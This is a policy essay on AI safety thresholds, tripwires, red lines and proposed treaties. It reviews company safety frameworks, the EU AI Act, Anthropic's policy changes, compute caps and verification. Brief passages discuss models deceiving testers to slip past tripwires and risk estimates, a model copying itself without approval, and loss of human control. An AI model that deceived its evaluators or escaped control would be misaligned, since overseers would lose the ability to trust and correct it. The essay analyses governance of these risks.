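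Capability tripwires, like probability estimates, can tempt developers to reach a convenient answer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic revised its policy in 2026 partly because the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher tripwire, which could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A numerical ceiling gives developers the same reason to produce a low risk estimate. Tripwires leave less room for this because outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a long chain of assumptions. But outsiders need access to the model, and someone other than the developer has to decide what the results mean. Karnofsky expects tripwires to succeed in the long run only with qualified outside auditors and regulatory backing.

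## How tripwires and red lines have fared in practice, 2023 to 2026

AI companies adopted tripwires quickly after 2023, mostly without the outside auditors and legal backing that Karnofsky thought tripwires would need. Each company wrote its own and judged for itself whether a model had reached them. Governments promised to agree on shared limits but had not done so by December 2026.

### What companies promised at Seoul

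At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It can define a threshold by the model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, where it is used, or anything else relevant. One company could therefore comply by treating a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and another by using a score on a hacking test.

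The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. In the firmest clause, a company agrees not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below its threshold. But the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether it can keep the risk below it. Another clause allows a company's approach to "evolve" if it publishes its reasons.

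At the same summit, 27 countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such thresholds would have given the companies a common standard, but two and a half years later each company still uses its own.

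Four more companies joined later. All the signatories were supposed to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit of February 2025, but METR counted only 12 published policies in December 2025. For biological risks, companies most often define their thresholds by capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents this as a compromise between risk, which is harder to measure, and training computation, which is a worse proxy for risk.

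### Twelve company policies scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the 12 policies commit companies to do. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They based the criteria on the framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

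| Company | Overall score | Analysing and evaluating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51% overall. It would score 75% on governance but 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, the group of criteria that covers risk ceilings and tripwires. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow committees and audits from banks or nuclear operators, but good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

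No company states a risk ceiling, meaning the highest probability of a given harm that it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and it does not set a tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI's dollar threshold is more than 100 times xAI's, but this doesn't show which company is more cautious, because neither gives a probability. A company that would accept a 1% chance of disaster could publish the same definition as one that would accept a chance of one in a million.

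The companies were equally vague about safeguards. None set a limit on how often users could get past its protections against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of attempts. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit, although Google DeepMind got half marks for explaining why certain capabilities call for certain levels of security.

Four companies scored 50% for their promises to halt, the highest score on that criterion. OpenAI promised to stop development at its "critical" tripwires until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

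OpenAI and Anthropic also left room to consider competitors' actions. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a tripwire without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little risk. This is a marginal-risk rule, and its baseline rises when a competitor fails to take adequate precautions.

The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would do badly. SaferAI designed the benchmark and also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The benchmark describes an ideal, so 34% shouldn't be read like an exam mark. But the finding that the policies state no probability doesn't depend on SaferAI's weighting of its criteria, and anyone can confirm it by reading them.

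### What experts want from thresholds

Experts are more willing than companies to endorse a system with several levels of risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford University, asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society in September and October 2024, and 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

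| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A company should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
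| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| There should be only one threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

The experts therefore supported something very close to the British triangle, including its test of gross disproportion. They also wanted separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage. On average, they did not support making a risk threshold binding, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to current risk estimates being unreliable. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

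This is a serious problem for a hybrid limit, which needs a binding ceiling. The same experts were much more willing to stop a model that had crossed a red line, defined in the survey as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. But the pause they endorsed would last only until the model no longer crossed the line, so a developer could presumably resume work after removing the capability.

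Experts disagreed most about whether any thresholds should depend on training computation, and almost as much about whether capability tripwires should determine when development pauses. Respondents outside the private sector moderately supported working backwards from a risk ceiling to a tripwire, as Koessler and colleagues propose, with an average score of 0.70. Private-sector respondents were neutral, averaging −0.08, but they made up only about a fifth of the total, so the size of the gap between the two groups is uncertain.

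The survey is also two years old, and its organisers warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have made thresholds seem desirable. It is better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether they think thresholds are the right tool.

### How Europe combines bans with risk tiers

The European Union has gone furthest in putting similar ideas into law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. For example, nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and employers may not use it to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

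Some of the EU AI Act's bans have exceptions. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but member states may allow it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Lawmakers wrote these exceptions into the Act, which is safer than letting each government decide later what counts as exceptional.

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, including those above the Act's computation threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling et al.).

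The Code's safety chapter requires each company to write acceptance criteria for risk, normally as a set of risk tiers. The company must define the tiers by capabilities, although it can add risk estimates and other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

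Suppose a company's first tier for biological weapons covers models that give no more help than a textbook, its second covers models that speed up a trained biologist, and its third covers models that can guide a beginner. The company might release a second-tier model with strong filters but withhold a third-tier one. Another company could define the tiers differently, as long as it justified them.

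The EU bans certain uses of AI and separately limits the remaining risk from dangerous models. No model is illegal merely because it is too capable, and the criteria for accepting risk set no common numerical ceiling. The EU's main improvement on the Seoul commitments is a regulator that can demand a company's reasons and penalise it if it breaks the law.

California's SB 53 makes a company's own policy partly enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Such a law also gives companies a reason to make their promises vague, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate".

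### What companies did near their tripwires

Tripwires have led companies to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" measures, which included stronger security for the model's weights and filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had passed the tripwire, though it had not established that it had. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "High" capability in biology.

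These are the best examples of tripwires working as intended, since both companies took on the burden of extra safeguards even though the evidence was inconclusive. They were also fairly easy cases, because both companies had safeguards they considered good enough, so neither had to give up a product. Higher tripwires would be a harder test, and the companies were less prepared for them. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy did not define the security or misuse protections needed at the next level, ASL-4. OpenAI described its security measures in detail for "High" models but not for "Critical" ones.

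xAI's policy became weaker around the time its models reached a tripwire. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack the safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give certain outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

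The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. The company might have decided that the tests measured danger poorly. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company is fixing a flawed threshold or weakening its commitment. A treaty could prevent this by requiring a government to publish its reasons before relaxing a tripwire, and to keep the old tripwire in force until the other parties have reviewed those reasons.

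### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, the part of the old policy that most resembled a halt. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, which Stelling and colleagues cite as evidence that companies can be more open about such changes.

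The main argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals continue. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies similarly argue that no single company or country can slow AI development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of development, but they don't ask for a pause. OpenAI has also called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

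Another argument for the change is that Anthropic may report its results more frankly without the threat of a pause. GovAI identified that threat as a reason for the company to avoid declaring that a higher tripwire had been reached.

The objection is that a tripwire matters most when stopping would be expensive, so people can't rely much on a promise that lapses before then. No company will stop if each waits for its competitors to stop first. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that policies measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

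The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic made in Seoul, where it agreed not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Anthropic has a partial defense, because the commitments allow approaches to evolve and it published its reasons. Either way, voluntary commitments are weak because a company that is willing to add a filter may not be willing to stop development alone. A treaty that also bound its competitors would remove its strongest argument for continuing.

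### A tripwire for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing with the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

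METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

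This gives some support to the honesty argument, because Anthropic declared that it had met a serious threshold. But the declaration was easier to make than it would have been under a policy that required the company to pause. The August report is a better test of self-assessment, and an outside reviewer found the company's assessment of risk in that report too low.

A rival government would also find it hard to check this kind of tripwire. METR had to examine confidential data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. A treaty would need inspectors whom both sides trusted to see such evidence without passing it on.

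Companies also disagree about how much acceleration should trigger a tripwire. OpenAI's policy sets its tripwire for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's estimate of a doubling is well short of that fivefold increase, though it measures something slightly different. The same rate of progress could therefore cross one company's tripwire while remaining far below another's.

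### The campaign for red lines by the end of 2026

Campaigners have tried to get governments to set the limits instead. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" operating by then. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

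The organisers' own plan was less ambitious. They suggested that by the end of the year the UN General Assembly might pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries might issue a statement to launch treaty talks. Either step would have started negotiations but not produced an enforceable agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the campaign cites as precedents, both took years to negotiate.

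The campaign deliberately endorses no particular red line, leaving the wording to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up in all their workshops:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This agreement about what to discuss is useful, but it doesn't settle where any line should be. Two governments could both want a rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks and still disagree about whether the rule should cover their own intelligence services.

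By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. But support for some kind of international limit had grown. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

### Leaders' statements in late 2026

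Later that month, a group of leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, came closest to endorsing an international tripwire. In a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), they called for companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

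Under that proposal, crossing a tripwire would lead to a meeting instead of a halt. This is a modest consequence, but any country could tell whether the meeting had taken place, and governments would have a chance to act before they had agreed on a ban. However, the leaders did not specify the capabilities, and they asked UN members only to explore the idea.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. British prime minister Andy Burnham nonetheless said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

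On 9 November France issued its own statement, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which builds on the Seoul commitments and the September statement. Six countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. They also agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

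The Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) criticized it as too weak. CeSIA also helps run the Global Call, so it had reason to be disappointed, but the criticism is fair because a signature means little unless somebody checks whether the company does what it agreed to. Mistral, a French developer, promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety policy and had still not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study. It also signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

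Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked for a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A hybrid limit would build on these measures, because setting a sensible ceiling requires evidence about incidents. But the reported appeal includes neither a list of prohibitions nor a maximum level of risk, and its deadline is almost a year later than the Global Call's.

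### The United States and China

The two countries with the most advanced AI industries have stayed out of these agreements. At the UN in September 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He added that his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely. In November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". That position would be hard to reconcile with a binding international ceiling.

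China's position is less clear. It signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes Premier Li Qiang in a list of political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. That list is only a rough guide to current policy, because it also includes US Vice President JD Vance, whose government opposes such rules, and Pope Francis, who died before the campaign began.

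The United States and China have agreed on one prohibition. In 2024 their leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a ban in the strict sense, but it has no inspections and covers something neither government is known to want. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails again at their 2026 summit, but the campaign's account of the summit mentions no new limit.

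## Making the tiers work together

Governments that agreed on a prohibition, a risk ceiling and a set of tripwires would still need rules for deciding which tier a model belongs in, what happens when assessors disagree, and how the limits change as AI improves. The most detailed rules of this kind are in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has a ban and a monitored tier but no risk ceiling.

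### Sorting a model into a tier

A company can calculate how much computation it will use to train a model before training starts, but testers can measure the model's abilities only once it exists. No one can estimate residual risk until the company has decided who will have access and which safeguards to use. A hybrid limit therefore requires classifying each model more than once.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model can do, but they use computation as the best proxy available at the training stage. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argued that computation alone should not decide whether a company may release a model, since many large models may be harmless. It favoured testing every model above a threshold and restricting only those found to be dangerous. The two positions are compatible because regulators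 have test results when a company wants to release a model, but not when it wants to start training. However, testing a finished model comes too late for anyone who thinks a dangerous model should not exist at all.

Different authorities may also assign models to tiers, as they would under the Future of Life Institute plan. If one country's regulator considers a model strongly autonomous and another's does not, the model is in Tier 3 in the first country and Tier 2 in the second. A treaty could apply the stricter classification everywhere until an international panel had reviewed it, although a government might use the rule to delay a foreign competitor.

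### When nobody can place the model

Suppose the ceiling is 0.001 a year and the plausible estimates for a model run from 0.000001 to 0.01. The burden of proof then decides the outcome. On the same evidence, the company can go ahead if the regulator has to prove that the risk is too high, but it must stop if it has to prove that the risk is low enough.

Scholefield and colleagues contrast Miotti, who puts the burden of proof on developers, with the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Such tests would be valuable under either rule, but they take time, and if the burden is on the government, the company can release its model before the results arrive.

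A compromise would be a provisional tier for models that nobody can classify. The developer could store the model securely and let outsiders test it, but could not release it. This would keep the burden on the developer while producing the evidence needed for a decision. It would not be enough if even storing the model posed an unacceptable risk.

The draft by Scher and colleagues resolves doubts against the developer. Other states may presume, without proving intent, that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If inspectors can't establish that a data centre's chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off. The draft allows sabotage and even military strikes against superintelligence projects as a last resort. To reduce the danger of a mistake, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within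 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

### Two models on either side of the cap

A treaty might cap models at 10^27 FLOP and limit the annual risk of a catastrophe to 0.001. It would ban a model that uses 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, even if assessors put its annual risk at 0.00001. But it would allow a model that uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP and has an estimated annual risk of 0.0009, which is 90 times higher.

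A defender of the cap can reply that the lower estimate may be untrustworthy. If models of that size can deceive testers, a dangerous model could receive the same low estimate as a safe one.

This reply is weak when the low estimate does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. For example, a huge model that can only forecast the weather may be safe because of its design. Scher and colleagues' agreement allows for such cases by letting its technical body authorise exceptions, including training runs above the cap, for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

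The reply also runs into trouble close to the boundary, because nothing about a model changes abruptly at 10^27 FLOP. If assessors can't trust an estimate for a model just above the cap, they have little reason to trust the same method just below it. A treaty could deal with this by tightening the ceiling as computation rises. For example, for a model that used *C* FLOP, where *C* is between 10^25 and 10^27:

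ceiling = 0.001 × 10^25 / *C*

At 9 × 10^26 FLOP the ceiling would be about 0.000011, so the second company's model would exceed it by a factor of about 80. The sudden jump at the cap would mostly disappear. The formula is only an illustration, but the larger safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues want in higher tiers would have a similar effect. But few large models might meet such a strict ceiling, and the ban would then in practice start well below the cap.

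### Caps that age

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a fixed cap on computation will allow more capable models every year. Two months of progress at that rate has the same effect as raising the cap by 20%, and a year of progress has the same effect as tripling it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti's treaty would have states review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has a review conference only every three years, during which progress would have the same effect as raising the cap 27-fold, though the agreement's technical body can propose changes at any time.

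Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

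Either country can therefore block a lower or higher cap. Deadlock favours the side that wants a looser limit, because a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The draft's restrictions on research would slow this drift but might not stop it. A safer rule would cut the cap on a fixed schedule, perhaps to a third of its level each year, unless every council member agreed to stop.

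Experts disagree about which way thresholds should move. The think tank CFG wants its threshold for high-risk models lowered as algorithms and hardware improve, which would keep it tied to a fixed level of capability. Transformer left the long-term question open, but suggested raising the threshold for testing if the next generation of models proved harmless, which would keep attention on the newest models.

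A treaty that combined a rising filter for testing with a falling cap could lose its middle tier. Suppose the filter starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises fivefold a year with the largest training runs, while the cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year. The gap between them would shrink by a factor of 15 each year and disappear in about 20 months. After that, every model large enough to need testing would be illegal, so the risk ceiling would not apply to any legal model. In a hybrid limit, the filter should fall along with the cap.

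A treaty that lowers its cap also needs rules for models that companies trained legally under the old one. If a limit on further training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, were too strict, a company might be unable to fix a newly discovered safety flaw. The treaty would therefore need an exception for fixes that add no new abilities.

### Who may lift the ban

The agency proposed in *Keep the Future Human* could raise the cap given something like provable guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest more conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and they would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carry out the work. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls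 for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

These conditions are reasonable but hard to apply. If 80% of specialists thought superintelligence was safe, one government might call that a consensus and another might point to the remaining 20%. The specialists would also have to judge from weaker systems, because nobody could legally build a superintelligence.

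Lifting the ban in steps would reduce guesswork. Governments could go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in seven steps, each raising the cap by no more than a factor of three. With a year of testing after each step, the process would take seven years. The steps would give little protection against an ability that appeared suddenly within one step, or that a model concealed.

A ban might also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may one day weigh the danger of a secret project succeeding against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A state leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal would at least warn the others.

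### Exceptions

Defensive research has a good claim to an exception. A government might want a powerful hacking model to find weaknesses in its hospitals and power stations before criminals do. But it could use the same model to attack another country's hospitals, and most armed forces describe their work as defensive. Inspectors could more easily enforce an exception that specified a building, an amount of computation and an end date than one based on purpose. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto exceptions, so neither could exempt itself without the other's consent.

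Proposals differ on what to do in an emergency. Keep the Future Human includes an initial American pause that the government could lift if other countries refused to take similar steps. Scher and colleagues would respond to a violation by stopping the violator, starting with measures such as sanctions. Letting states match a suspected violation would be dangerous, because one false accusation could end the ban. But force is a credible threat mainly against weaker states, because attacking data centres in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

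A joint laboratory is a permanent exception, since it may do research that companies may not. The governments that own it would also judge whether its work was safe, and they would be reluctant to close a project they had paid for. If the risk ceiling applied only to companies, the most dangerous research would have no numerical limit. The laboratory should have a ceiling at least as strict as the one for companies, with assessors who don't work for it. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making a global project one of the conditions for ending the halt, not an exception to it.

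### What a rival can check

Outsiders can measure computation much more easily than risk. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

A high compute cap is easier to enforce than a low one. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives other states time to find it, but it would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Enforcing a low cap therefore requires finding very small clusters, and better algorithms would make enforcement harder. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would have to fall to less than one chip within three years.

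Inspectors also need to know what the chips are used for, since the draft allows running an old model but prohibits training a large new one. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors can limit the connection speed. They can also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator described it accurately. Aguirre would eventually have chips report their use directly to an international agency. Scher and colleagues consider current chips too easy to tamper with and cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure ones, so they would rely on on-site inspectors until then.

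Rival governments could check whether a country obeys a compute cap, but they have no similar way to check its risk estimates, which depend on disclosure and judgement. A government could therefore comply with the cap while understating the risk of every model below it.

Even the compute rules have gaps. Under the draft, the Executive Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Military and intelligence data centres might also get less intrusive checks. Both countries may refuse to sign without these concessions, but the concessions weaken inspection where a secret project is most likely to be.

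### Who certifies the models

National certification is the easiest system to set up, because each government approves its own companies' models, but it gives governments a reason to be lenient. Under mutual recognition, national AI safety institutes would accept one another's test results. Scholefield and colleagues think an international agreement would probably need mutual recognition, because the most thorough tests require secret information and access to a model's internal workings, which only the developer's home institute may have. A country importing the model would then depend on the government with the most to gain from approving it.

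An international body could certify governments instead of models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would check whether states met shared standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Such a body would need fewer inspectors and less access to company secrets than one that tested every model, but it could miss a bad risk estimate by an otherwise competent regulator.

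Scher and colleagues rely on the United States and China, the two main rivals, to check each other. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run on site and in writing, and the developer would have to disclose all its code and data to the technical body. This is strong protection against lenient inspection, but it gives a competitor's government a veto and possibly a view of the company's methods. That may be acceptable during a halt, when nobody is supposed to be racing, but companies still competing below a cap would object much more strongly.

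Different tiers could use different systems. Inspectors from rival states could enforce the cap, which depends on a fairly simple measurement. National institutes could assess risk under the ceiling, and outsiders could check some of their decisions.

### Agreeing the ban first

Governments might agree on a ban years before they agree on an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a "hybrid convention" with detailed rules where states already agree and general commitments elsewhere. Under this plan, a prohibition and its inspections could start immediately, and the risk ceiling could follow in a protocol.

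Agreements made under a convention can take effect many years after it. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the United Nations climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was a rare exception, taking effect only about four months after its parent convention. To avoid long delays, Villalobos and Maas suggest listing the required protocols in the convention, perhaps with deadlines.

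The deadline for agreeing on a ceiling needs a consequence, and the convention could, for example, forbid the release of any model that had reached a tripwire until members agreed. Governments with leading AI companies would then want a quick agreement, though they would also push for a lenient number. Some states might join the convention but not the protocol, and would then be bound only by the ban. Because treaties are hard to amend, the figures should go in a protocol or annex that members can change more easily.

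Scher and colleagues outline the opposite order as one possible path. The United States and China would begin with declarations and shared information, then test ways to verify chip use, and adopt the full ban last. The better order depends on how strict the ban is. States could probably start enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP with the detection methods they already have, while a cap of 10^24 would need the inspection system first.

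### Combined faults or combined protection

Critics can object that a hybrid limit blocks some harmless models, as bans do, and relies on doubtful estimates, as ceilings do. Supporters reply that each part covers a gap in the other.

Both are right. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap, the tripwires and the ceiling each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 5% of harmless ones. If a model has to pass all three and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.8% of dangerous models but stop about 14% of harmless ones. That is a good trade if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a moderate increase in fraud.

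The errors probably aren't independent. Assessors often base risk estimates on the same capability tests that the tripwires use, so a model that deceives the testers may get past both the tripwires and the ceiling. If the two always fail together, 4% of dangerous models get through, five times as many as before. The cap helps because a model can't change how much computation its training used. But it doesn't stop a small, efficient, deceptive model, so a hybrid limit could miss such a model completely.

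### One model from plan to release

A treaty could require testing of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27 FLOP. A model below the ban would be allowed to add at most 0.001 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack, and assessors would have to use the top of their plausible range for that increase.

A company plans to train a model on 100,000 H100s for 117 days at 40% of their top speed, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It will also use training data written by an older model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre's counting rule adds the two, for a total of 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the new model in the middle tier. Foreign inspectors confirm that the number of chips and their power use match the plan.

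Halfway through training, the model reaches the early-warning level for biology. The company may continue but has to improve the security of the model's weights before training ends. After training, testers find that the model has no prohibited abilities, such as copying itself without approval. A trial with novices gives inconclusive results on biological weapons. Because the testers can't rule out that the model has reached the tripwire, the treaty's safeguards become compulsory.

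The home country's assessors expect two groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help. At worst, they think, unblocked help would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.01. Assessors in a second country accept that figure but expect six groups. The added risk depends on how many attempts the safeguards block:

| Share of attempts blocked | Added risk with two groups | Added risk with six groups |
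|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 97% | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

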